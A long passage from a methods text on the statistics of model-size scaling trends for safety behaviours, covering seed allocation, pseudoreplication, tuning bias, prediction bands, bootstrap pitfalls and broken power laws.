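A team with a fixed number of runs has to choose between new sizes and repeats of old ones. With the same three standard deviations and even spacing over two decades, typical 95% half-widths for the slope are:

| Design | Training runs | Half-width, logits per decade |
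|---|---|---|
| 5 sizes, 1 seed | 5 | 0.49 |
| 5 sizes, 3 seeds | 15 | 0.37 |
| 7 sizes, 1 seed | 7 | 0.36 |
| 7 sizes, 2 seeds | 14 | 0.29 |
| 5 sizes, unlimited seeds | – | 0.28 |
| 10 sizes, 1 seed | 10 | 0.28 |

Seven sizes with two seeds each (14 runs) work better than five sizes with three seeds each (15 runs). Ten sizes with one seed each do as well as five sizes with any number of seeds. Adding a size helps more because it gives an independent draw of all three errors and another degree of freedom, while adding a seed only reduces one of those errors by averaging.

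The seven-size design also needs only about three quarters as much compute, if the compute for a run grows with the square of model size. Nearly all of the compute then goes to the largest model, which this design trains twice instead of three times.

Adding seeds is more practical than adding sizes in other situations. A released family may have no more sizes between its smallest and largest models. If the only sizes left to add are above the current range, they can take far too much compute. Extending five sizes from 0.1B–10B to 32B and 100B, with one run each, would take about a hundred times the compute of the original five runs, although the wider span would also narrow the interval. A new size may also need its own search for good training settings. Five sizes need 42 seeds each, or 210 runs in total, to match the 0.29 of the seven-size design. The two extra sizes require more runs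 than that if the search at each size exceeds about 100 runs.

### Why repeats do not count as sizes

With three seeds at each of five sizes, fitting a line to all fifteen results gives the same slope as fitting it to the five averages, but the interval is too narrow. The calculation treats the fifteen results as independent evidence about the effect of size, when the three at each size share the same test questions and any peculiarities of that size. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. With the standard deviations above, the interval's half-width would shrink from 0.37 to about 0.18, and a study of a behaviour with no trend would report one about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

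Treating each question as a separate data point is a worse mistake. Suppose a team trains one model at each of five sizes, asks each about 800 questions and runs a logistic regression on all 4,000 answers. If the regression has no separate error term for each size, its interval reflects only the question error and has a half-width of 0.12, when it should be 0.49. With no true trend, the interval would exclude zero 42% of the time. Adding questions makes this worse, because the interval keeps shrinking while the seed and size errors don't change.

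The simplest remedy is to average the seeds at each size and fit the line to the averages, with m − 2 degrees of freedom for m sizes. The random term that Warton and Hui add to logistic regression has the same effect if each size has its own term. Canale's protocol recommends resampling whole sizes as well as prompts and seeds, because departures from the line occur at the level of the size. The model behind the published exponents has an error term for each run but none for each size, so it treats the two runs at each Pythia size as separate observations. The interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the spam task is therefore somewhat too narrow if each size has its own departure from the line.

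### How much seeds differ

Few developers train the same language model many times, so good data on seeds are scarce. The best public source is *PolyPythias* (2025), in which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues retrained the five smallest Pythia models, from 14M to 410M parameters. They added nine runs to the original at each size, making fifty in all. Each new seed changed both the model's starting parameters and how the training text was shuffled into batches.

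Ordinary accuracy ended up similar across seeds of the same size on four multiple-choice and word-prediction tasks that every size could do better than chance. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410M, which had sudden jumps in training loss and drops in accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged both as more than two standard deviations from the average for their size.

Two bad runs in ten give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 56%. But if a study had only one run per size and the 410M run failed, the trend would falsely appear to level off at the top. The failures also occurred at the largest of the five sizes, so it isn't safe to assume that bigger models train more reliably. A jump in the loss is easy to spot if the developer publishes the training log. Stopping a bad run early is harder, because the team could predict final accuracy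 from statistics of the model's parameters only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Seeds with similar average scores can still answer many individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared seeds question by question using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when all answers match. Kappa settled at about 0.5, which means that two seeds would give the same answer about 62% of the time on questions with four equally popular options. A safety test built from a few dozen prompts will therefore vary more between seeds than a broad accuracy score does.

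The measures closest to a safety behaviour in this study were tests of gender bias, and their scores varied widely between seeds. The team suspects that this is because the tests are small or contain poor items, rather than because the models differ so much in bias. The interval around a fitted trend would be about as wide in either case, but if the team is right, narrowing it would take a better test rather than more training runs.

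How the spread changes with size is still unclear. The paper plots medians and the middle half of the seeds, but it rescaled the scores within each size before calculating the variances it reports, so those cannot be compared across sizes. Choshen and colleagues reported differences of up to 4% in training loss between runs, but that figure covers many kinds of model. They also surveyed published experiments on training methods and found no widely adopted change that rested on a difference of less than 4%. Van der Wal and colleagues list earlier collections of repeated runs, including 25 versions of BERT at one size, ten GPT-2 models at two sizes and ten Llama-2 models at 7B. The 7B set is not public. A team that studies larger models will usually have to measure its own seed variation or borrow a figure from small ones.

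### What a fine-tuning seed leaves out

Repeating a run with different seeds measures only the variation that arises after the runs separate. Canale studied how much training it takes to correct unwanted behaviours, and every run started from a released Qwen2.5 model and added a small trainable component to it. Three seeds at 7B therefore all start from the same pretrained model, and would all inherit anything unusual about Alibaba's single pretraining run at that size.

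In the variance formula, pretraining variation then moves from the seed term to the size term, where repeats can't reduce it. Close agreement between fine-tuning seeds is good evidence that fine-tuning is stable, but it is not evidence of what another pretraining run would have given. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned models from scratch, so they captured both sources of variation.

PolyPythias lets a team measure the variation that comes from pretraining, at least for small models. The team can apply the same fine-tuning to all ten pretrained versions of a 160M or 410M model and compare the spread in results with the spread from ten fine-tuning seeds on one version. At 160M, three extra runs vary only the data and three vary only the starting parameters, so the team can tell which of the two matters more.

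### One run at 72B

Canale's sycophancy experiment shows how much a single run at the end of the size range can affect the result. Each test item described a person with a stated view and then asked a question, and a model counted as sycophantic when its answer matched that view. Canale trained seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, to answer as they would have without the description, and recorded how many training examples brought the matching rate down to 55%. Canale used three fine-tuning seeds at every size except 72B, which had only one because of the budget.

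The 14B and 32B models needed few examples. The 72B run stayed close to the target and needed between 2,048 and 4,096. The compute required, which grows with both the number of examples and the size of the model, rose with an exponent of 4.1 between 32B and 72B. A fit to the sizes from 7B up gave an exponent of 1.22, and an exponent above 1 means that the compute needed for correction grows faster than model size. On its own, this result seemed to show that sycophancy becomes much harder to fix in the largest models, but the interval around the 1.22 estimate, from 0.17 to 2.27, was already a reason for caution.

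Canale then ran two more seeds at 72B. Both reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, in line with the smaller models, and the exponent for models of 7B and larger fell to 0.93. The two runs took 13.9 GPU-hours, compared with 68 for the 67 runs in the original plan.

The odd run still affects the 0.93 estimate, since it is one of three runs at 72B. In an ordinary least-squares fit, a sixteenfold excess in one of those runs would raise the exponent by about 0.36. Dropping the run because it looks wrong would not be legitimate, since it is a real outcome of training a 72B model this way. If one correction in three really takes sixteen times as many examples, a safety team would want to know. An average is also a poor summary of seeds that fall into two groups.

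Adding seeds only where a result looks strange can also introduce bias, because errors that look plausible go uncorrected. If the 72B result had been wrong but looked ordinary, no one would have rechecked it. To address this, Canale kept the preregistered analysis as the main result and reported the three-seed version beside it. Planning equal repeats at the largest size from the start would have avoided the problem.

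### Two thousand items, 55 questions

The sycophancy test had 2,000 items, but they came from only 55 different questions, each repeated with many invented people. Answers to the same question tend to be correlated, so the items provide less information than 2,000 independent ones would.

The usual correction divides the number of items by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of items per question (here about 36) and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. The 2,000 items are then equivalent to about 250 independent ones if ρ is 0.2, and to 55 if ρ is 1. At a rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points for 2,000 independent items, 3.2 for 250 and 6.7 for 55.

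Canale measured the effect directly by resampling the questions with replacement 400 times and refitting the exponent each time. Each draw kept each question's items together and was the same for every run. For sycophancy, resampling the questions alone gave the exponent a standard deviation of 0.18. The published interval of 0.52–1.27 had reflected only the spread between runs. Adding the two variances widened it by nearly 60%, to 0.30–1.49. None of the study's verdicts changed, partly because the one on sycophancy was already "undetermined".

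Using one draw for every run was the right choice because all the models had answered the same questions. A question that is equally provocative at every size moves the whole line up or down without tilting it, which is a good reason to use identical questions throughout a study. Only questions whose effect depends on size change the slope, and they can change it a lot. Before any correction, sycophancy rose with size in the same models, mostly because of questions about politics. On two other sets, about AI research and philosophy, the models were already close to the maximum from 1.5B or 3B up. A test with fewer political questions would have shown a gentler slope, however many items it contained. Researchers should report the number of distinct questions next to the number of items, and write new questions before adding variations of old ones.

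### How tuning can create a slope

The errors described so far are random, and more measurement reduces at least some of them. Poor tuning, however, can push results in the same direction in every run at a given size. Researchers choose the learning rate, batch size and other settings (hyperparameters) before training, and a bad choice produces a worse model than that size could have given.

Lourie and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the number of random configurations they could choose from at each size. They fitted a scaling law for training loss to models with 4M to 34M parameters and compared it with models of up to 268M.

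| Configurations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Still too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | A visible law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

By comparison, the much-debated choice of which parameters to count made little difference. All six definitions that they tried gave a reasonable law.

Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4M, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134M. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including a good configuration at 4M and a 73% chance at 134M. Reaching 73% at 4M takes sixteen tries.

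Tuning every size the same way can produce a false slope. With four tries at each size, the small models will usually fall well short of their best loss and the larger ones will come close, so loss appears to improve with size faster than it really does. Lourie and colleagues derive a shortfall roughly proportional to M^(−2/γ) after M random tries, where γ is the effective number of settings that matter. In their experiments, γ fell towards one as the models grew. Ignoring random noise, 100 tries with two effective settings get as close to the best loss as about 14 tries with one, or nearly 900 with three.

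Uneven tuning can make the estimated slope of a safety behaviour too low or too high. Suppose a developer trains five evenly spaced sizes over two decades, and poor tuning adds 0.5 logits of misbehaviour to the smallest model only. The smallest size has a weight of −0.4 in the slope, so the estimate drops by 0.2 logits per decade, about half of the slope in the invented example. Now suppose the developer instead tunes carefully at 0.1B, where runs take less compute, and uses the same settings for the larger models. If those settings suit the 10B model badly enough to add 0.5 logits there, the slope rises by 0.2. More seeds would narrow the interval around the wrong slope without correcting either mistake.

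The same settings can suit some model sizes better than others. Canale used one learning rate for all sizes, and only the smallest model lost general ability while it was being corrected. Small models may be more prone to this loss, or the learning rate may have suited this one less well.

The way a team picks its best configuration can also create a false slope. If it picks the one with the least misbehaviour, the result partly reflects luck, and more so the more configurations it tries. The best of 4 equally good configurations beats their average by about 1.03 standard deviations, and the best of 16 by 1.77. With seed noise of 0.20 logits, trying 16 configurations at the smallest size and 4 at the largest would create a false gap of 0.15 logits between the two sizes. The team can avoid most of this by choosing on training loss or another measure separate from the behaviour, or by rerunning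 the chosen configuration with fresh seeds and plotting only the new results.

Tuning runs can't replace runs with different random seeds. Lourie and colleagues kept the seeds fixed throughout their search, so their hundreds of runs show the effect of settings but almost nothing about the effect of chance.

A team that studies released models can't retune the pretraining, so any flaw in it becomes part of the size-level deviation. The team can still tune whatever it adds, such as a probe, an attack or a round of safety training. It should plot the best result so far against the number of configurations tried, and compare sizes only after the curve has levelled off at every size, which will usually take the most configurations for small models.

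### Where repeats help most

Equal numbers of seeds at each size are easy to defend but rarely the most efficient, because some points influence the answer more than others. For a forecast, the influence of each point follows from the formula for the line. The forecast at a new size x* is the average result plus the slope times the distance from the average size:

forecast = ȳ + slope × (x* − x̄)

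The slope gives each result a weight of (x − x̄) / Sxx, as before, and the average gives each of the m results a weight of 1/m. Collecting the terms gives

forecast = Σ h y, with h = 1/m + (x* − x̄)(x − x̄) / Sxx

The weight h is a point's leverage. An error in the result at one size shifts the forecast by h times that error.

Lourie and colleagues work through the case of four evenly spaced sizes with a target one step beyond the largest. Measured in steps from the centre, the sizes lie at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the target is at 2.5, and Sxx is 5. The leverage is then 0.25 + 0.5 times the position. In the invented example, this is the situation of a developer who has tested the first four models and wants to forecast the 10B one:

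| Size | 0.1B | 0.32B | 1B | 3.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Logit of the rate | −2.20 | −1.82 | −1.90 | −1.32 |

The forecast is −1.32 + (−1.90 + 2.20) / 2, or −1.17, which is a rate of 24%, compared with the 10B model's measured rate of 20%. If the 3.2B model had misbehaved 17% of the time instead of 21%, the forecast would have been 19%. Changing the 0.32B result would not have changed the forecast. For a forecast from all five sizes to 100B, the weights, from smallest to largest model, are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

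If every run costs the same, the rule for extrapolation designs is to allocate seeds to each size in proportion to the absolute value of its leverage. In the four-size case, that means twice as many seeds at 3.2B as at either 0.1B or 1B. The 0.32B model needs only one run, which the developer should keep because it helps show whether the trend is straight. For a claim about the slope alone, the extra seeds should go to the smallest and largest models. Canale's plan had the fewest seeds at 72B, which is one of those two ends.

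When larger runs take more compute, the number of seeds at each size should be proportional to the leverage divided by the square root of the compute per run. If each step up in size takes four times as much compute, the ratio of seeds across the four sizes, from smallest to largest, becomes 4 : 0 : 1 : 1. The smallest model gets the most seeds, but the largest still takes about three quarters of the compute. Lourie and colleagues find a similar pattern for tuning runs. In their example, the largest size gets about 20% fewer runs than the next one down but uses three times as much compute. They have not yet tried the plan in practice.

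Redistributing seeds across sizes improves the forecast only modestly when the size and question errors are substantial. With the standard deviations used earlier, three seeds at each of the four sizes give the fitted forecast a standard error of 0.22 logits. Moving two seeds from 0.32B to 3.2B lowers it to 0.21. With unlimited seeds, it would still be 0.17, and only better questions or more sizes could lower it further.

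## Fitting the trend and putting a band on its extrapolation

Fitting a line to the results across model sizes takes a few minutes. Calculating the band around a forecast needs more care, because several popular methods fail when there are only a handful of sizes.

### The fit, step by step

The first step is to average the logits of the seeds at each size, which leaves one point per size.

Ordinary least squares treats every model size as equally precise. Weighted least squares gives each size a weight of one over its variance, which helps when one model had far fewer seeds or questions than the rest. That variance has to include the size-level deviation. Suppose the 10B model answered 200 questions and the others 800. Its question variance is four times theirs, but if seeds and size add 0.02 to the variance at every size, its total variance is only about twice theirs (0.059 against 0.030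 at a rate of 15%). It should therefore get about half the weight of the others, not the quarter that question variance alone would imply. In the invented example, all five models answered the same prompts, and the slope is 0.42 with or without weights.

Weights also matter when rates are very low. Li and colleagues advise against the common practice of taking logarithms and fitting a straight line, because the transformation exaggerates errors at small values. Logits have the same drawback. A change from 1% to 2% moves the logit by 0.70, while one from 10% to 11% moves it by 0.11. A weighted fit corrects for this by giving less weight to low rates, where the logit's variance is larger.

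The t formula then gives an interval for the slope, which was 0.07 to 0.77 for the five invented models. The team should then list the residuals in order of model size. In the example, they alternate between positive and negative, so they show no sign of a bend, though five points would reveal only a large one.

The last step is to repeat the fit with each size left out.

| Size left out | Slope | 95% interval | Forecast at 100B |
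|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 29% |
| 0.1B | 0.37 | −0.42 to 1.16 | 28% |
| 0.32B | 0.46 | −0.09 to 1.00 | 30% |
| 1B | 0.42 | −0.02 to 0.86 | 30% |
| 3.2B | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 | 26% |
| 10B | 0.51 | −0.23 to 1.24 | 34% |

Dropping any one of the five models leaves the slope between 0.37 and 0.51, so no single model is responsible for the upward trend. But every interval for the slope from four sizes includes zero, partly because the multiplier t rises from 3.2 to 4.3. The developer therefore needs all five models to claim a rise.

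### Hierarchical and censored models

A hierarchical model fits all the runs at once, with separate error terms for sizes, seeds and questions. If every size has the same number of seeds, it gives almost the same line as a simple fit to the averages, so the simple fit is enough. The hierarchical model is useful when the numbers of seeds are very unequal, say ten at 0.1B and one at 10B, because it estimates the weight for each size from the data. It also lets a study of several behaviours or model families pool its evidence about the scatter.

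However, a model with a term for size-level deviations can't estimate that term well from five sizes. Fitting software sometimes estimates it as zero, which makes the interval as narrow as if every run were a separate size. A team that uses such a model should compare the model's interval with the simple one and, if the model's is narrower, be able to explain why.

Some results are only bounds. Canale's odd run at 72B needed between 2,048 and 4,096 training examples. If a run doesn't reach its target within the budget, we know only that it needs more examples than the most the team tried. If a model doesn't misbehave in 100 prompts, we know only that its rate of misbehaviour is probably low. Leaving such results out removes the most extreme model sizes. Recording the limit as the result is also wrong, and it flattens a rising trend if the largest model is the one that reached the limit.

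A censored model avoids both mistakes. Like an ordinary model with normal noise, it is fitted by finding the line that makes the observations most probable. An exact result contributes the probability density at its value, a bound contributes the total probability of everything beyond it, and a bracket contributes the probability between its two ends. A bracket that spans a factor of two adds an error of about 0.2 to the natural logarithm of the result, so its midpoint is accurate enough if the scatter is much larger than that.

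### The band at 100B

A forecast for a new model can miss because that model departs from the true line by its own scatter, which has variance σ². The fitted line may also be too high or too low at the average size, and this error has variance σ²/m. Finally, the slope may be wrong, which matters more the further the target x* is from the average size x̄. This adds a variance of σ²(x* − x̄)²/Sxx. The errors in height and slope are uncorrelated because the weights that produce the slope sum to zero, so all the variances add. With the scatter s in place of the unknown σ, the prediction interval is

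half-width = t(m − 2) × s × √(1 + 1/m + (x* − x̄)² / Sxx)

Dropping the first 1 inside the square root gives the confidence interval for the line itself.

In the invented example, 100B is two decades above the average size of 1B. The terms inside the root are 1, 0.2 and 4/2.5, which sum to 2.8. The half-width is 3.18 × 0.174 × √2.8, or 0.93 logits, around a forecast of −0.88. Converted back to rates, the forecast is 29%, with a range of 14% to 51%. The confidence interval for the line is a little narrower, at 16% to 47%.

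| Target | Forecast from five sizes | Range | Forecast from three sizes | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 25% | 13–43% | 23% | 5–64% |
| 100B | 29% | 14–51% | 27% | 4–74% |
| 1,000B | 39% | 16–68% | 35% | 3–89% |

The three sizes are the first, third and fifth models, as before. Their forecasts are close to those from all five, so reporting only the central values would hide almost all of the difference in quality. At 100B, the range from three sizes includes rates far below anything the developer measured and rates more than three times as high.

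The formula assumes that the new model has the same scatter as the others, which requires testing it with about as many seeds and questions as they had. It also assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the trend stays straight all the way to the target.

### Resampling a handful of sizes

Many researchers use a bootstrap instead of the t formula. They draw sizes at random with replacement, refit the line, repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the slopes. With three sizes there are only 27 equally likely draws. Three of them contain only one size, so they don't determine a line. Eighteen contain two different sizes and give the line through those two points, and the other six reproduce the original data.

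Bootstrap resampling of the first, third and fifth invented models can produce only three slopes, 0.30, 0.41 and 0.51, however many draws are made. The bootstrap interval would therefore run from 0.30 to 0.51 and seem to show a clear rise, but the t interval runs from −0.40 to 1.21, which includes zero.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, when they measured how uncertainty about the next word falls with more preceding text. For one corpus, they trusted only the first three points of the curve, but they called a bootstrap on three points "essentially degenerate" and used four to estimate the error. For a different exponent, they compared the bootstrap with the ordinary standard error of the slope. Both gave 0.06 with fifteen points, but with six points the bootstrap gave 0.16 and the ordinary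 formula 0.13. A bootstrap on few points can therefore also be too wide, because some draws contain mostly neighbouring points and give erratic slopes.

Another version keeps every size and resamples the residuals. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov flip the sign of each residual at random, add it back to the fitted curve and refit, 4,000 times per curve. With five sizes there are only 32 patterns of signs. In the invented example, the most extreme patterns give slopes of 0.31 and 0.54, so no choice of percentiles could give an interval as wide as the t interval of 0.07 to 0.77. The residuals are also smaller on average than the true errors, because least squares fits the line as closely as possible to the points.

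Some studies refit the trend to random subsamples, each with 90% of the runs, and report the spread of the estimates. This spread is about a third of the true standard error, because any two subsamples share most of their data. For an average of n results, leaving out d at random gives a variance across subsamples of d/(n − d) times the true variance of the average, or one ninth of it at 90%. The delete-d jackknife corrects this by multiplying the spread by √((n − d)/d), which is 3 for 90% subsamples and 2 for 80%.

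The leave-one-out table provides a check on the slope's standard error. Its five slopes have a standard deviation of 0.052. Multiplying this by √4, the factor for leaving out one of five sizes, gives a standard error of 0.104, close to the 0.110 from the ordinary formula. A 95% interval still requires multiplying the standard error by 3.18, the value for three degrees of freedom.

Even a correct resampling method shows only how much the fit would change with different runs, not whether the curve has the right shape. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) fitted six formulas for training loss to several collections of runs and tested them on the runs with the most compute. For small networks that classify handwritten digits, the standard formula typically missed the loss by a factor of about 1.4, an error of 0.331 on the logarithmic scale. Across 200 bootstrap resamples, the middle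 95% of errors lay between 0.328 and 0.334, a spread much smaller than the error itself. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that their exponents shifted with the range of points they fitted, and their bootstrap intervals do not cover those shifts.

### The Chinchilla intervals and what to report

The best-known case of implausibly narrow intervals involves Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Its developers, Hoffmann and colleagues, published an influential formula for how to divide computing power between model size and training data:

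loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters stand for fitted parameters. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) extracted the data from a figure in the original paper, refitted the formula and got different parameters. They also calculated that intervals as narrow as the published ones would require more than 600,000 training runs, but the developers had probably done fewer than 500. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the published intervals were about 35 times too narrow.

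The fitting software was a large part of the problem. The parameters of a formula like this can't be solved for directly, so a program adjusts them step by step from starting values. The Chinchilla developers later traced their poor fit to a program that had stopped too early. A program that barely moves from its starting values returns almost the same answer for every resample, which makes the interval far too narrow.

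When Li and colleagues refitted the 245 reconstructed runs, the result depended on the starting values. Their program ended almost exactly at the published parameters when it started there, but a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. A straight line avoids this problem because a formula gives its best slope directly. Anyone who fits a more complicated curve to a few sizes should start from many points and check that the good fits agree.

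Readers can rarely check for such errors. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 gave a quantified scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted it, 19 provided analysis code and 17 released their scores or trained models. Most did not report any meaningful test of the law.

The survey ends with a checklist. It asks for:

- the formula and the reason for choosing it
- the number of models, their sizes and their training data
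- how the researchers counted parameters and chose training settings
- the metric, and which checkpoints they measured
- the fitting method, including its starting values
- any points they dropped
- how they tested the fit

A study with five sizes can report much of this in one small table that gives the result, the number of seeds and the number of distinct questions for each size, so that any reader can redo the fit. The text should also state the scatter, the degrees of freedom and whether the band is for the line or for a new model.

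### An unknown floor

A logit fit assumes that the outcome levels off at 0 or 100%, but many quantities level off somewhere else. For example, if some of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect probe may have a measured error above zero. The usual curve for such quantities is E + A × N^(−b), which falls towards a floor E as model size N grows. The floor is a third parameter, so five sizes leave only two degrees of freedom and three sizes leave none.

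Leaving the floor out of the fit can badly distort the trend. Suppose a probe's true error is 0.10 + 0.10 × N^(−0.5), where N is in billions of parameters and 0.10 is the floor. A team measures the error without noise at five sizes from 0.1B to 10B, and it falls from 0.42 to 0.13. A straight line fitted on log-log axes has an R² of 0.97, but its exponent is −0.25, half the true one. It forecasts an error of 0.07 at 100B, below the floor, when the true value is 0.11. Barkeshli and colleagues found in their experiments that leaving out the floor can understate an exponent more than twofold.

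Including the floor makes distant forecasts very uncertain. Lourie and colleagues compared independent fits to training loss, each based on 128 runs at 4M, 8M, 17M and 34M parameters. The curves agreed well near those sizes but spread apart at larger ones, because the estimates of the floor varied greatly between samples. The rest of the formula shrinks as models grow, so a forecast far enough out is little more than an estimate of the floor. The data contain almost no information about the floor until the curve begins to flatten.

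This can even reverse a comparison. In the experiment on normalization layers, the newer arrangement did better over the range of sizes that Lourie and colleagues measured. When they fitted a separate floor for each arrangement, the older one appeared to overtake the newer one beyond that range, but when they fitted a single floor for both, the newer one stayed ahead. They trust the comparison more close to the data, and a developer choosing between two kinds of safety training should do the same.

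### Several curves through the same points

Other two-parameter curves fit the five invented rates as well as the line in logits does. Examples are a power law in the rate, a straight line in the rate, and a logit of the form a − b × N^(−0.25), which levels off as the rate approaches a maximum of 27%.

| Curve | R² on its own scale | Forecast at 100B | Forecast at 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in logits | 0.83 | 29% | 39% |
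| Power law in the rate | 0.83 | 31% | 44% |
| Straight line in the rate | 0.82 | 26% | 32% |
| Logit that levels off | 0.83 | 23% | 25% |

Between 0.1B and 10B, the four curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so these data cannot distinguish them. At 1,000B, the highest forecast is nearly twice the lowest.

One remedy is to calculate a prediction interval for each plausible curve and report the lowest and highest limits as an envelope. At 100B, the envelope of these four curves extends from 13% to 67%, compared with 14% to 51% for the line in logits alone. An envelope has no exact coverage, since it varies with the curves the team thought of, but it shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve.

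The choice of formula can matter even for a short extrapolation. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers several times. They fitted three formulas to models with up to eight loops and predicted the loss with sixteen. The typical error was 0.257 for a formula in which every loop adds the same capacity, 0.031 for one in which the gains diminish but never stop, and 0.009 for one in which they level off. After a single doubling, the worst formula's error was therefore 28 times the best's. The formulas ranked the same on held-out model sizes, with errors of 0.111, 0.021 and 0.013.

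However, no curve is a safe default. In Bryant and Liu's tests, an older formula that bounds the loss from above and below had a somewhat lower error than the Chinchilla formula on handwritten digits (0.295 against 0.331), but about twice the error on children's stories (0.331 against 0.167).

### Testing a forecast before relying on it

The most direct test is to fit the trend to the smaller models, record the forecast and its band for the largest, and only then measure the largest. In the invented example, the four-model forecast at 10B is 24%, with a band from 8% to 53%. The measured 20% falls inside the band, but this is weak support for the line because nearly any plausible result would have done so. A held-out size is a demanding test only when the band is narrow enough that a plausible result could fall outside it.

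A small percentage error can also be less impressive than it seems. In *M3*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model of stock-market orders at five sizes and fitted a Chinchilla-type formula to its loss. They left out each size in turn and predicted its loss with an average error of 0.66%. A fit to models of up to 366M parameters predicted the loss of the 1.27B model to within 0.53%. But according to their formula, the loss at those two sizes differs by only about 1.1% for the same amount of data, so a guess of no change would have missed by only that much. For a safety trend, too, the error should be compared with the size of the change being predicted.

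Conformal prediction replaces the t formula with a record of past errors. The team makes a series of forecasts, measures how far each one missed and sets the band's width to cover the required share of the misses. Bryant and Liu recommend the approach because any formula can fail on new data, as theirs did in two of 18 tests, where a rival formula did better. The method assumes that the next error will resemble the earlier ones, so the earlier forecasts must also extrapolate to larger models over a similar distance. Errors on sizes in the middle of the range would make the band too narrow.

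With few model sizes, there are too few past forecast errors to set the width of the band. A band as wide as the largest of k past errors covers the next error with probability k/(k + 1), so 95% coverage needs at least 19 past errors. If each fit uses at least three sizes, the hypothetical developer can check only two forecasts of the next size up. These miss by 0.35 and 0.21 logits, so a band of ±0.35 logits has 67% coverage for a model half an order of magnitude larger than the largest in the fit. For a 100B model, the developer would have to use errors from studies of other behaviours or model families.

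The developer can also borrow information from other model families through a prior. Suppose the same behaviour had slopes averaging 0.30 in earlier families, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Combining this prior with the developer's own estimate of 0.42 (standard error 0.11) gives a slope of 0.38 (standard error 0.09). This small gain in precision depends on a strong assumption, that slopes in earlier families are informative about the new one. Bryant and Liu, by contrast, treat every fit as specific to one architecture, training set and recipe.

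Borrowing the scatter would help more and is probably safer, because two families can have similar scatter even if their trends differ. If the scatter were known to be 0.174 logits, the range at 100B would narrow from 14–51% to 19–42%.

Researchers have checked these approaches over quite different distances:

| Approach | What they predicted | Furthest target |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out larger size | Probe error (Wu and Wei) | The next size up, two to three times larger in Qwen2.5 |
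| Held-out larger size | Loss of a market model (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.5 times the largest fitted size |
| Held-out larger size | Language model loss (Lourie and colleagues) | 8 times |
| Held-out larger size | Language model loss in Pythia (Choshen and colleagues) | 34 times |
| Size effect from other families | Language model loss in OPT (Choshen and colleagues) | 20 times, with an error of 37% |
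| Comparison of several curves | Loss of looped models (Chen and colleagues) | Twice the number of loops |
| Errors for a conformal band | Loss in several domains (Bryant and Liu) | The tenth of runs with the most compute |

In these tests, only extrapolations of language model loss have stayed accurate over a distance like the one from 10B to 100B, and loss is much less noisy than most safety behaviours. If the developer has to give a figure for 100B now, the envelope of 13% to 67% reflects the uncertainty better than the 14% to 51% band from a single curve. Measuring a 32B model first would test the fitted line and, if the scatter stayed the same, narrow the band in logits by almost 30%.

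## Checking for bends, reversals and thresholds

Every forecast so far assumes that the trend keeps its shape from the smallest model to the target. A team can check this only over the sizes it has measured. Checking for bends takes more sizes than fitting a trend without them, because each bend adds parameters to the curve.

### How many sizes each curve needs

A curve with as many parameters as there are model sizes can usually pass through all the points, just as a straight line passes through any two. Testing the fit takes at least one more size than the curve has parameters, so that a poor fit can leave a residual.

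| Curve | Parameters | Fewest sizes that leave a residual |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 3 |
| Power law with a floor | 3 | 4 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 4 |
| Floor plus two power laws | 5 | 6 |
| Broken power law, one bend | 6 | 7 |
| Broken power law, two bends | 9 | 10 |

Extra seeds make each point more precise but don't change this count. Sharing a parameter between several curves does help. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a study of training methods, fits a floor plus two power laws to the loss. It uses the same floor for all the methods it compares, so each method needs only four parameters of its own.

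The broken power law comes from Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, who borrowed the idea from astrophysics. On log-log axes it consists of nearly straight segments joined by smooth bends. With one bend the formula is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x / d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here y is the outcome, such as an error rate, and x is the model's size. The other symbols are the six parameters:

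- a is the floor, the value that y approaches in very large models if the curve keeps falling
- b sets the height of the curve
- c₀ sets the first slope, which is −c₀ on log-log axes once the floor is subtracted
- d₁ is the size at the middle of the bend
- c₁ is the change at the bend, after which the slope is −(c₀ + c₁)
- f₁ sets how gradual the bend is, with smaller values making it sharper

Well below d₁, the term (x / d₁)^(1/f₁) is close to zero and the bracket is close to 1, which leaves the ordinary power law a + b x^(−c₀). Well above d₁, the whole factor is close to (x / d₁)^(−c₁), which adds −c₁ to the slope. The middle 80% of the change in slope happens within about 1.9 × f₁ decades, so a bend with f₁ = 1 would fill nearly the whole range of a two-decade study. If c₁ is negative and larger in magnitude than c₀, the curve turns upwards after the bend, so the same formula can describe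 a reversal. Each further bend multiplies the second term by another bracket with three more parameters.

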